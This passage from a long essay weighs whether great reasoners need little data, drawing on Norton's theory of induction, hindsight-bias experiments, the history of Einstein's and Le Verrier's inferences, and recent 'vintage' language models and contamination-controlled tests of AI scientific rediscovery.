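- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

The arguments have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element nearly always share a melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. In Norton's view, facts of this kind always determine whether an inductive argument is good, and no general rule could replace them.

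Norton's account explains why very little data is sometimes enough. Marie Curie confidently described the crystal form of radium chloride in general when she had prepared only a tiny amount of it. She could generalize from one sample because chemists had already learned, from a century of work on other crystals, that each such substance has a characteristic crystal form.

Norton's critics ask how chemists know that elements are uniform. They must have learned it by induction, which on Norton's account depended on further facts, and so on without end. Norton answers that the facts support one another, as the stones in an arch do. A Bayesian objects that one rule covers both cases if the reasoner starts with a strong prior that samples of an element are alike. This is true, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior, which comes from chemistry. The no-free-lunch theorems also support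 Norton, since they imply that no learner does best in every possible world.

Norton's argument counts less against principles that work in many fields but not all. Randomisation depends on the fact that a coin toss has nothing to do with a patient's health or the quality of the soil, and this holds in hospitals, farms and factories. His theory allows for another principle as useful as randomisation but gives no reason to expect one. It suggests that a superintelligence would save data mainly by knowing more facts.

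### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, doubts clever principles for a different reason. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he looks back on 70 years of AI research. Researchers kept building their own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision into their programs, but in each field, simpler programs that used more computing eventually did better. Deep Blue, for example, defeated the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

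In the essay, Sutton argues against relying on knowledge about particular subjects, though people sometimes cite it as a case against any new principle of inference. He recommends search and learning because they are general and keep improving as computers do. A new principle with the same two qualities would fit his advice, and Cowsik and colleagues present their zero-data method as an extension of it.

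Sutton's lesson also depends on having enough data to learn from, or a simulator, as in chess, that can generate more. Shalyt and colleagues accept the lesson for fields with plenty of data but argue that new physics often begins where data are scarce or misunderstood.

Patel thinks that even recent progress in AI has come more from data than from better learning. He describes companies hiring hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes. As evidence, he notes that openly released models were only about four months behind the best private ones. Competitors can collect a model's answers to copy its data, but not its training methods. If he is right, any secret principles the leading companies had by mid-2026 weren't giving them much of a lead.

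### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| People use a better learning principle (Sutskever) | One change in training will greatly reduce the data needed in many fields at once |
| People start with more knowledge | Machines will learn as fast as people once they have the same knowledge |
| Discovery needs abduction (Zahavy) | Models trained on text will derive consequences but won't propose new axioms until they can simulate the physical world |
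| Discovery is compression (Schmidhuber) | Programs that look for shorter descriptions will find new theories, even when the old ones fit the data |
| Good inference rests on local facts (Norton) | A method that saves data in one field will help elsewhere only where similar facts hold |
| General methods and computing win (Sutton) | More computing will eventually overtake methods that rely on built-in knowledge of a subject |

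The zero-data experiment is awkward for a strict reading of Norton, because the same practice helped with speech, pictures and music. He could reply that all three contain repetition and nested parts, which is a fact about them. Cowsik and colleagues found that DNA did not follow the same pattern of improvement as the other data, so it would be useful for studying the limits of such practice.

A fair test of Sutskever's view would be to give a model and a group of students the same textbook on a subject new to all of them, then compare what they can do with it. The subject's basic ideas would have to be unfamiliar, as well as its vocabulary, or whoever already knew more would again have an advantage.

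## How can past breakthroughs be judged without hindsight?

Arguments about undiscovered principles of inference rely heavily on a few famous discoveries, such as Gauss's recovery of Ceres and Einstein's theory of gravity, which seem to show that great reasoners need little data. Everyone who cites these cases knows how they ended, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it, a tendency psychologists call *hindsight bias*.

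### A war in Nepal

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff randomly divided students in Israel into five groups and asked them to read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence presenting a different one of four possible outcomes as what really happened, so three groups read a false ending. The students then gave a probability to each of the four outcomes.

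| Outcome | Probability from students who read no ending | Probability from students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Gurkha victory | 21 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability after reading that it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The odds roughly doubled, so learning the outcome had about the same effect as one bit of evidence.

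The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who had read that the British won rated this fact 5.8 on average, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1.

Some of this could be reasonable, because an outcome can teach people something about its causes. So Fischhoff told another set of students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had read no ending. Others guessed how students without an ending had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Judging how foreseeable general relativity was in 1907 requires setting the ending aside in the same way, which these students could hardly do.

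Later research suggests the bias is real but modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size on a different scale. A difference of that size means a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65 per cent of people who don't. Both analyses found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for other material, so the effect on judgements about history may be below average.

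Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants, and two failures. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful 608-participant repeat of a related study in which people judged the results of scientific experiments.

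Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't seem to reduce it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that warning people has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might.

An error of one bit matters even though picking out a theory can take thirty, because most discoveries depend on several decisions and the errors multiply. Suppose a discovery depended on five decisions, each with an even chance of going right, so that its overall chance was one in 32. Someone who overestimates the odds of each right decision by one bit, or a factor of two, will put the overall chance at about one in eight.

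### Simple theories, famous winners and obvious clues

Hindsight affects the debate about data efficiency in three ways. One is that a successful theory looks simple once its concepts exist. Einstein's equations now fit on one line, but in 1912 he did not know which mathematics he needed. Weinstein (2023) reports in *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* that Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, who came back the next day with the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed. Measuring the length of Einstein's theory in today's notation leaves out this search. Fischhoff makes a similar point about mazes, which seem to have few wrong turns when you solve them backwards from the exit.

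Another problem is that we mainly remember the people who guessed right. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted rings in an invisible fluid that filled all space. The theory was elegant and rested on a few general principles, and able British physicists worked on it for about two decades, but it was wrong. Few people outside the history of science have heard of it, so it seldom comes up when someone asks whether physicists can work out the laws of nature by thinking.

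With hindsight, we also know which data mattered. Around 1900, astronomers could not fully explain the motions of Mercury, Venus, the Moon and Encke's comet. Only Mercury's orbit turned out to require a new theory of gravity. The Moon seemed to wander because astronomers kept time by the Earth's rotation, which is not perfectly steady. Jets of gas were pushing the comet, and the problem with Venus went away when the data improved. A physicist in 1900 did not know which of these four problems held a clue about gravity.

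### The laws behind the laws

People on several sides of this debate use general relativity as their example, including Zahavy, who argues from it that compression can't produce new theories. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky says that Einstein started from how he thought a universe ought to work. It seemed wrong to Einstein that someone in a closed room could detect the room's speed, and ruling that out led him to special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time. He then wanted to rule out detecting acceleration as well.

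Einstein also knew, as other physicists did, that a body's resistance to being pushed is always exactly proportional to its weight, which is why heavy and light objects fall together. This would make sense if gravity were a kind of inertia and the Earth were following the nearest thing to a straight line through curved space and time. On Yudkowsky's account, Einstein spent years learning the mathematics, wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, and found that it explained Mercury's orbit.

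Yudkowsky treats this as Bayesian inference on a higher level. Einstein worked out what the known laws of physics had in common and used this to predict the next law, rather than looking for an equation that fitted the motions of the planets. His hypotheses were about the character of physical law, and every known law was a piece of evidence, so he did use data, but it was data that physicists already had.

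Yudkowsky imagines another Earth to show how easily people could misjudge such a feat. Physicists there keep Newton's law and patch it, adding one correction for Mercury, another for clocks in aeroplanes and another for starlight, until someone combines the patches into general relativity. People there would insist that nobody could have found the theory without all those measurements. This is a good argument, and Fischhoff's experiments support it. Hindsight makes whatever happened look inevitable, so if a discovery took decades of data, people will tend to think it needed that much.

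But Yudkowsky goes further and says that Einstein completed the whole chain of reasoning without any mistake that new evidence had to correct. Yudkowsky also tells those who ask how Einstein could have known he was right, "Do not criticize people when they turn out to be right!" That is poor advice for measuring how well a way of reasoning works, because if you examine only its failures, you can't tell how often its successes were due to luck.

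### Eight years of wrong turnings

Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, and many of his notes and letters survive. In *Arch and scaffold*, Janssen and Renn (2015) use them to reconstruct how he found his *field equations*, which describe how matter curves space and time.

| Date | What Einstein concluded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1912 | A first theory, for gravity that does not change with time | It broke the conservation of momentum, and he had to alter it |
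| Winter 1912–13 | Nearly correct field equations, in his Zurich notebook | He rejected them |
| Spring 1913 | Different equations, known as the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory | He defended them for over two years |
| August 1913 | An argument that equations of the most general kind were impossible | The argument was wrong |
| November 1914 | A proof that only the Entwurf equations would do | He found the flaw in October 1915 |
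| 4 November 1915 | A return to the equations in the notebook | He revised them a week later |
| 25 November 1915 | The final equations | Physicists still use them |

The rejection in the notebook came from a misunderstanding about coordinates, the labels physicists give to places and times. A law of nature that holds for any choice of labels is hard to compare with Newton's law, which physicists normally write for one simple choice. Today they make the comparison using whatever labels suit the problem, without changing the law. Einstein made his choice of labels part of the law, so it had to work for every problem. The resulting equations no longer treated rotation as he wanted, and he had trouble making them conserve energy and momentum. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, note that historians still disagree about why he used coordinates this way.

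In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what the Entwurf theory implied for the motion of Mercury's perihelion. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) follows the calculation through the two men's surviving notes. Their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds per century, and Einstein wrote beside it that he had checked it independently. They had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, the answer was a hundred times too large. The correct figure was 18 arcseconds. Astronomers at the time put the unexplained motion at 45 arcseconds, give or take 5, so the theory fell short by more than five times the stated uncertainty.

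Einstein and Besso looked for other effects that could explain the rest. The Sun's rotation was the main candidate, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein published nothing about the 18 arcseconds and carried on with the theory.

Janssen and Renn think this was perfectly rational. A result of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, but one that explained part of the gap was only a disappointment. They have a point, because the result has to be judged against the alternatives. Newton's law explained none of the gap unless astronomers added unseen matter, so the Entwurf theory was an improvement. Its 18 arcseconds would have looked like a reason to reject it only if a rival theory had predicted about 45. Einstein had already written down equations in the Zurich notebook that lead to 43, but he had apparently rejected them without working out what they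 implied for Mercury.

Besso also warned Einstein in 1913 that the theory might not treat rotation as he hoped. Einstein checked and thought it did, a mistake Weinstein traces to a sign error in the calculation. When Einstein repeated the check in September 1915, the theory failed. In October he found a flaw in his proof that the theory was unique, and by early November he had gone back to the notebook equations. He was also in a hurry, because the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. On 18 November he announced that the new theory gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds, using methods he and Besso had developed two years earlier.

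### What did the correcting?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to Yudkowsky's account in the comments under the essay. He pointed out that Einstein spent 1913 to 1915 on the wrong path, and that one of the main reasons he abandoned it was a prediction for Mercury that was too small by a factor of two. Aaronson suggested that even Einstein might not have been a Bayesian superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied "Correction accepted" and added that Einstein was not even close to being one.

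The correction is right, but Mercury may have had less to do with Einstein's decision to abandon the theory than it suggests. He listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons, in letters that the Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript* discusses, but he had known the figure for more than two years. Then, in the autumn of 1915, he found two mistakes in his own reasoning, and he needed no new observation to find either. Mercury was more useful afterwards, when it gave him a strong reason to trust the replacement theory.

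Einstein wrote to a friend in December 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, and he tested his theory against it as soon as he had a testable version. So it is also misleading to say that he used Mercury only at the end.

Einstein avoided another correction by luck, as a later commenter on *Einstein's Speed* noticed. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, less than half the true amount. Astronomers tried to measure the bending during two eclipses, but rain stopped them in Brazil in 1912, and in 1914 the First World War broke out and Russia interned most of a German expedition. By the time astronomers got usable photographs in 1919, Einstein had the right number. If the weather had been better in 1912, he might be known today for a prediction that failed.

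Einstein's later recollections are a poor guide to how he found the equations of general relativity. He said they could be found only by a purely formal principle, which Janssen and Renn call selective amnesia. They argue that he reached the final equations mainly by changing one element of the Entwurf theory, guided by physical requirements, and that the mathematics then confirmed he was on the right path. His simplified account served to justify his last three decades of work, in which he looked for elegant mathematics that would unify gravity and electromagnetism. He never found a unified theory, and any estimate of how well this method works, even for Einstein, should include those thirty years.

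### What survives of the argument

Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, examines which ideas actually led Einstein to general relativity and finds problems with the famous ones. Einstein wanted the inertia of each body to come entirely from the other matter in the universe, but his finished theory doesn't work that way, and he eventually dropped the idea. He also wanted all motion to be relative, and thought that equations valid in any coordinates would achieve this. In 1917 a critic pointed out that a clever enough theorist could write almost any theory in that form. Even his starting point, that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, failed completely in his earlier Entwurf theory, but he kept that theory despite the failure.

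Norton gives more credit to plain requirements, above all that energy and momentum must be conserved. When one of Einstein's grand principles conflicted with conservation, Einstein gave priority to conservation. Norton adds that attempts to decide what physical theories must be like without relying on experience are "rarely successful".

Physicists trusted conservation because it had held in every experiment for decades. They had even more direct evidence that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, because by 1890 Loránd Eötvös had tested this to about one part in twenty million. Einstein did derive a new law from old ones, as Yudkowsky describes, but the most useful old laws were precise summaries of many measurements.

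A reader of *Einstein's Speed* asked what percentage of scientists who reasoned like Einstein had been right. For gravity, roughly one theory in six was right. Between 1912 and 1914 Max Abraham, Gunnar Nordström and Gustav Mie also proposed theories of gravity, mostly by asking what would fit with relativity and the rest of physics. Their theories were wrong, as were Einstein's theories of 1912 and 1913, which leaves general relativity as the one success.

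Reasoning that narrows Yudkowsky's 4.3 billion possible equations to six candidates has supplied more than 29 of the 32 bits needed to identify the right one. That is remarkable progress, but the last two or three bits still matter, because a physicist who picks one of the six at random will be wrong five times out of six.

A judge who preferred simple theories could well have chosen Nordström's theory of gravity over Einstein's. It describes gravity with one number at each point of space and time, while Einstein's needs ten. It also agreed with special relativity, conserved energy and made all bodies fall alike. Its main faults were that it made Mercury's orbit turn backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century and did not bend starlight, and people needed observations to know that these were faults.

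The case supports the waste claim quite well. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit since 1859, and Einstein needed no measurement from after 1907 to reach his final equations. A reasoner who calculated faster might have tested the notebook equations against Mercury in 1913 and saved more than two years. The case is weaker evidence that pure thought can pick the single correct theory. We are also discussing it because Einstein succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often similar reasoning would succeed elsewhere.

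### One planet found and one imagined

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier provides a better test because he made the same inference twice. By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity. Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated where that planet must be. On 23 September 1846, his first night of looking, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in England.

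Le Verrier then turned to Mercury, whose orbit did not match his calculations either, as *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury* explains. In 1859 he proposed that one or more unseen bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor wrote to him to report seeing a small dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited the doctor and believed him, and the supposed planet was soon named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan at eclipses for about fifty years, and two of them reported seeing it in 1878, but it does not exist.

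Nobody could have told the two inferences apart by their quality. Le Verrier used the same law and the same kind of discrepancy for both, and by 1859, when he proposed Vulcan, he had already predicted Neptune correctly. If anything, Vulcan was the more reasonable guess, because Newton's law had by then passed another test. Yudkowsky's rule of looking at the character of known laws would also have favoured it.

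Some astronomers considered changing the law of gravity instead, for both Uranus and Mercury. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, suspected that Newton's law might not hold as far out as Uranus. For Mercury, Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Changing the law was wrong for Uranus and right for Mercury, although Hall's change failed when astronomers checked it against the Moon. A reasoner who always assumed an unseen body, or always assumed the law was wrong, would have been right in only one of the two cases.

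Two cases are still a very small sample. Astronomers have inferred other unseen bodies from unexplained motions, and some of those results are much less famous than Neptune.

| Unexplained motion | Proposed cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uranus, 1846 | A planet beyond it | Neptune, found the same year |
| Sirius, 1844 | A faint companion star | Seen in 1862 |
| Mercury, 1859 | A planet or smaller bodies inside its orbit | None found |
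| Uranus again, 1915 | A large planet beyond Neptune | Pluto turned up in the search, but it is thousands of times too light |
| Barnard's Star, 1963 | A giant planet | An error caused by the telescope |

Percival Lowell predicted a planet of nearly seven times the Earth's mass, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about six degrees from one of the positions Lowell gave. For years this looked like a success similar to the prediction of Neptune. But Pluto is far too small to disturb Uranus, and the remaining errors in the orbit of Uranus disappeared once a spacecraft had measured Neptune's mass accurately. Lowell's prediction came close by chance, but anyone who judged it in 1931 would have counted it as a major success for reasoning from little data.

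Two successes in five isn't a reliable estimate of the success rate, because these are cases that somebody thought worth recording. But they do show how much the estimate depends on which cases are included, since someone who knew only about Neptune would put the rate at 100 per cent.

### A procedure for scoring the past

A fairer assessment of sparse-data reasoning would take five steps:

1. Fix a date, and use only documents from before it.
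2. List all the open problems of the time and all the serious proposals for solving them, including those that later failed.
3. Give the list to judges who do not know the outcomes, and ask them for probabilities.
4. Score these probabilities, and any that scientists stated at the time, against what happened.
5. Count how often people who reasoned from sparse data were wrong.

Suppose the date is 1 January 1914 and the problem is Mercury's orbit. The list would include the theories of Nordström, Mie and Abraham, and the Entwurf theory. It would also include Hugo von Seeliger's 1906 proposal, which many astronomers then accepted, that dust near the Sun was pulling on Mercury. General relativity would not be on the list, because nobody had published it and Einstein had rejected the nearest thing to it. A judge could have weighed every proposal on the list perfectly and still not have found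 the right answer. Judges would therefore need to give a probability to "none of these", and the score for that entry would be one of the more interesting results.

Forecasts are easy to score. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. If Le Verrier had given both Neptune and Vulcan a 90 per cent probability of existing, his scores would be 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. Someone who said 50 per cent both times would average 0.25. One confident failure can therefore outweigh a brilliant success in the score, even if the scientist is famous for the success.

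Scientists rarely stated probabilities, but they did state margins of error. Max Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical measurements of the speed of light and other constants with the values that physicists later accepted. The later values fell outside the stated margins much more often than they should have. Their study is one of the few attempts to score scientists' confidence over a long period, and it suggests that judges should treat confident claims from the past, including Einstein's, with some caution.

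Forecasting researchers have made more use of predictions recorded in advance. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that simple statistical rules did better than the experts. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) let psychologists bet on whether published findings would hold up when other teams repeated the studies. Market prices correctly predicted the results for 29 of 41 studies. These projects avoid hindsight because participants commit to their forecasts before the answer exists. But they cover questions that can be answered quickly, and nobody has yet collected decades of probabilities for new physical theories.

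Historians have their own version of the second step. Herbert Butterfield complained in 1931 about histories that praise people for anticipating the present. In the 1970s the sociologist David Bloor proposed explaining true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause, which gives scholars a reason to study failures as carefully as successes. This approach has produced many detailed accounts of rejected theories but no count of how often scientific beliefs turned out to be right, because most historians are more interested in why people held them.

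Patent judges also have to guard against hindsight. An American inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a skilled person at the time, but almost any invention may seem obvious to a judge who has already seen it. In 1966 the US Supreme Court said that courts could look at whether people had long needed a solution and whether others had tried and failed to find one. A judge can check both without having to imagine not knowing about the invention. The same test works for science. Able astronomers tried for more than fifty years to explain Mercury's orbit before general relativity did, and that is better evidence that the theory was hard to find than how natural it seems to anyone now.

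The count in the last step will probably be too favourable, because fewer records of failures survive. The notes on Mercury survive because Besso kept them. Janssen and Renn think Einstein would almost certainly have thrown them away. Historians did not know until the late 1980s that Einstein had done the calculation in 1913. Theorists must have abandoned many more ideas without leaving any written record.

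Such a test would also need a fair number of cases. With 25 independent cases, the estimated success rate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 10 per cent, but not 40 per cent from 30.

Hiding the outcomes is the hardest step. Fischhoff could do it because his students had never heard of the war in Nepal, but a physicist who knows enough to judge a theory of gravity from 1914 also knows which theory won. Changing the names would fool very few physicists. Judges from outside physics wouldn't know the answer, but they couldn't follow the arguments. One option is to use a language model trained only on text written before the chosen date. That text could include what a physicist of the time would have read, without revealing what came next.

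## Can AI systems rediscover science they have never read?

Researchers have begun to build *vintage models*, language models trained only on text written before a chosen date. If such a model worked out a later discovery from what scientists knew at the time, nobody could attribute its success to hindsight. Other researchers test AI systems on disguised episodes from history, simulated worlds with made-up laws, or experiments with unpublished results.

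### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) calls this the "Einstein Test". Hassabis meant it as a test of general intelligence and did not mention data efficiency. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of a talk in Bangalore, he says today's systems clearly couldn't pass and success is still a few years away. He also doubts that a system can learn which questions are worth asking just by reading, and expects it to need experiments of its own, as graduate students do.

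A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. The system would still have to find the field equations, but it wouldn't need any new observations, because existing measurements of Mercury's orbit were enough to count against rivals such as Nordström's theory. With a cutoff of 1906, the system would also have to come up with the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.

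Five researchers published a fuller procedure in May 2026. A committee of experts picks a breakthrough that the system has not seen and gives the system everything known before that breakthrough. A second team acts as research assistants and supplies the result of any experiment the system asks for that people could have done at the time. If the experiment wasn't feasible then, the system can design another, and the team carries it out. The system passes if its final answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

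With this procedure, the team could compare the number of experiments the system requested with the number the original scientists had. The proposed score records only whether the system succeeds. A system that passed after requesting ten thousand measurements would be impressive, but it would not be evidence that a superintelligence needs less data.

### Vintage models so far

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis (also known as GPT-1900) on text from before 1900 to see whether it would arrive at quantum theory and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Hla described phenomena to the model such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal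 that light comes in packets. It mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics but showed little understanding of it.

The answer about pulses is weak evidence of even a moment of insight. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory at length, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. A model that gives many answers will also sometimes give one that resembles the truth. To judge this answer, we would need to know how many others the model gave and whether anything distinguished this one from them.

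We can learn even less from the model's failures, because it is very weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several vintage models on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing gets about 25 per cent right.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 37 per cent | 24 per cent |
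| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43 per cent | 28 per cent |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 56 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Qwen3-4B (a modern model) | 4 billion | 2025 | 77 per cent | 52 per cent |

The model did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so it was too weak to find general relativity. Zahavy argues that language models can't make the leap to a new hypothesis, and he would have predicted the same failure. The result therefore doesn't show whether he is right about stronger models.

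The comparison is a little unfair to the vintage models, since some of the questions assume later knowledge. Talkie's developers checked this by building a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but trained on web text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the two models. They suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

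They also tested whether talkie could learn to write computer programs, which did not exist in 1930. They showed it a few examples in Python and gave it 100 attempts at each problem. It solved only very simple ones. In its best-known success, it saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Vintage models improved slowly as they got larger. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on inventions from just after the cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

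There isn't enough old text to train a vintage model as large as today's best systems by present methods. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens, and talkie from 260 billion. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion, which is still a small fraction of what leading models use. Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from library books, and Royal Society papers make up about one part in 800. A vintage model that passed the Einstein test would therefore have to learn much more from each page than current models do. In that respect the test bears on data efficiency, but it measures how well a system learns from text written by scientists who had already made the observations.

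### How a prompt can give the answer away

Testers know which theory won, so their prompts can contain part of the answer. Hla gave his model the thought experiment about a person in a lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein considered the idea behind it the happiest thought of his life, and a model that receives it in a prompt doesn't have to think of it.

The photoelectric effect poses a similar problem. Physicists knew about the effect before 1900, but Philipp Lenard didn't publish its most puzzling feature until 1902. He found that brighter light knocks out more electrons but does not make them move faster. A model limited to text from before 1902 could learn this only from the prompt.

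Even a bare description of a problem can give a model information about the solution. Around 1900, astronomers knew of four unexplained motions, including Mercury's. If each seemed equally likely to need a new theory of gravity, a prompt that mentions only Mercury supplies two bits of information. A prompt that also omits unseen planets, dust and measurement errors as possible explanations supplies more. Testers could avoid this by giving the model every open problem in a survey article of the time, in the original wording, and letting it choose which to work on.

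*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field, which makes it harder for a model to recite what it has read. But somebody who knows the solution still has to write the puzzle, and posing it well may be most of the work of making the discovery.

### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Later knowledge also gets into the training text. Libraries stamp old books, editors add footnotes to new editions, and catalogues record wrong dates. When a user asked talkie who was president in 1936, it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt, whom Americans first elected almost two years after its cutoff. It also listed several of his laws, with some of the dates wrong. A community-built model of classical Chinese was supposed to contain no knowledge from after 1424. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that the model's developer later found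 eighteenth-century editorial material in 19 per cent of its training documents.

Developers can introduce leaks too. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern AI software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, so talkie's developers used older software. Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can also introduce leaks, because developers usually use examples from a modern model. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's example answers from pre-1913 documents, and allowed only words that appear in the source passage plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

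Telling a strong modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 would be much easier, but Yakura and colleagues point out that this doesn't reliably suppress later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. The model may avoid the word "spacetime" and still use later physics to get to the right equations.

Developers measure leakage by how surprising a model finds descriptions of later events:

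surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^-90, its surprise is 0.9 bits per byte. Surprise should usually be higher for events that are absent from the model's training data. Levine and colleagues used talkie to score nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times*, and its surprise was higher for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Vintage models' surprise rose for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. The modern model is needed as a control because descriptions of recent events might be harder to predict for other reasons, such as unusual names.

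These averages can show that a cutoff has mostly worked, but they can't rule out a stray page about relativity. One such page could ruin an Einstein test while hardly changing an average over thousands of wars, elections and inventions.

A small effect is hard to interpret when modern astronomy may have leaked into the training data, as *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) shows. De Bernardis trained a model with 110 million parameters on general books, after filtering out passages on modern astronomy, and then trained a copy further on ancient and medieval astronomy. Each model completed 1,680 passages. A plain statement that the Earth moves appeared in 4.2 per cent of the first model's completions and 3.3 per cent of the copy's. Most of the completions were only partly coherent.

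A few sentences about a moving Earth that the filter missed would explain the results at least as well as the models having assembled the idea from other material. The general books included fairly recent ones, and the astronomy collection included works by Ptolemy and Aristotle, who discussed a moving Earth in order to argue against it.

### Famous episodes in disguise

Testers can also use a modern model and hide which episode they are asking about. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave an open model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations for each episode and asked which was a real reinterpretation of the facts. Random guessing would be right half the time. Three episodes came from history, and the researchers made up two more. In the first version of the test, the model saw the real names. In the second, the researchers replaced every name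 but kept the figures showing how well each explanation fitted the data. In the third, they removed those figures as well.

| Episode | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, no figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Dark energy or grey dust in space | 67 per cent | 42 per cent | 50 per cent |
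| The two made-up episodes | 83 per cent | 25 per cent | 38 per cent |
| All 60 trials | 87 per cent | 48 per cent | 53 per cent |

The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling answers. Relativity seems to be an exception, but one consistent with that conclusion, because its formula contains 1/√(1 − v²), which a model that saw it in training can recognise even when the variables are renamed. On the other episodes, the model got only 17 of the 48 disguised trials right.

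The made-up episodes fit this explanation less well. The model can't have read about them, yet its score still fell from 83 to 25 per cent when the names changed. Ordinary words may have helped it to reason in a way that meaningless labels could not. "Dust", for example, suggests something that dims light. The researchers acknowledge that changing the names in school arithmetic problems also affects models' scores. The experiment gives good reason not to trust a model's verdict on famous cases, but with five episodes and one fairly small model, it is poor evidence about whether stronger models can judge unfamiliar theories.

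It also tests only the choice between two explanations that someone else has proposed. Even a perfect score would supply only one bit of information per episode, whereas Einstein's difficulty in 1911 was that nobody had yet proposed the right explanation.

### Worlds with made-up laws

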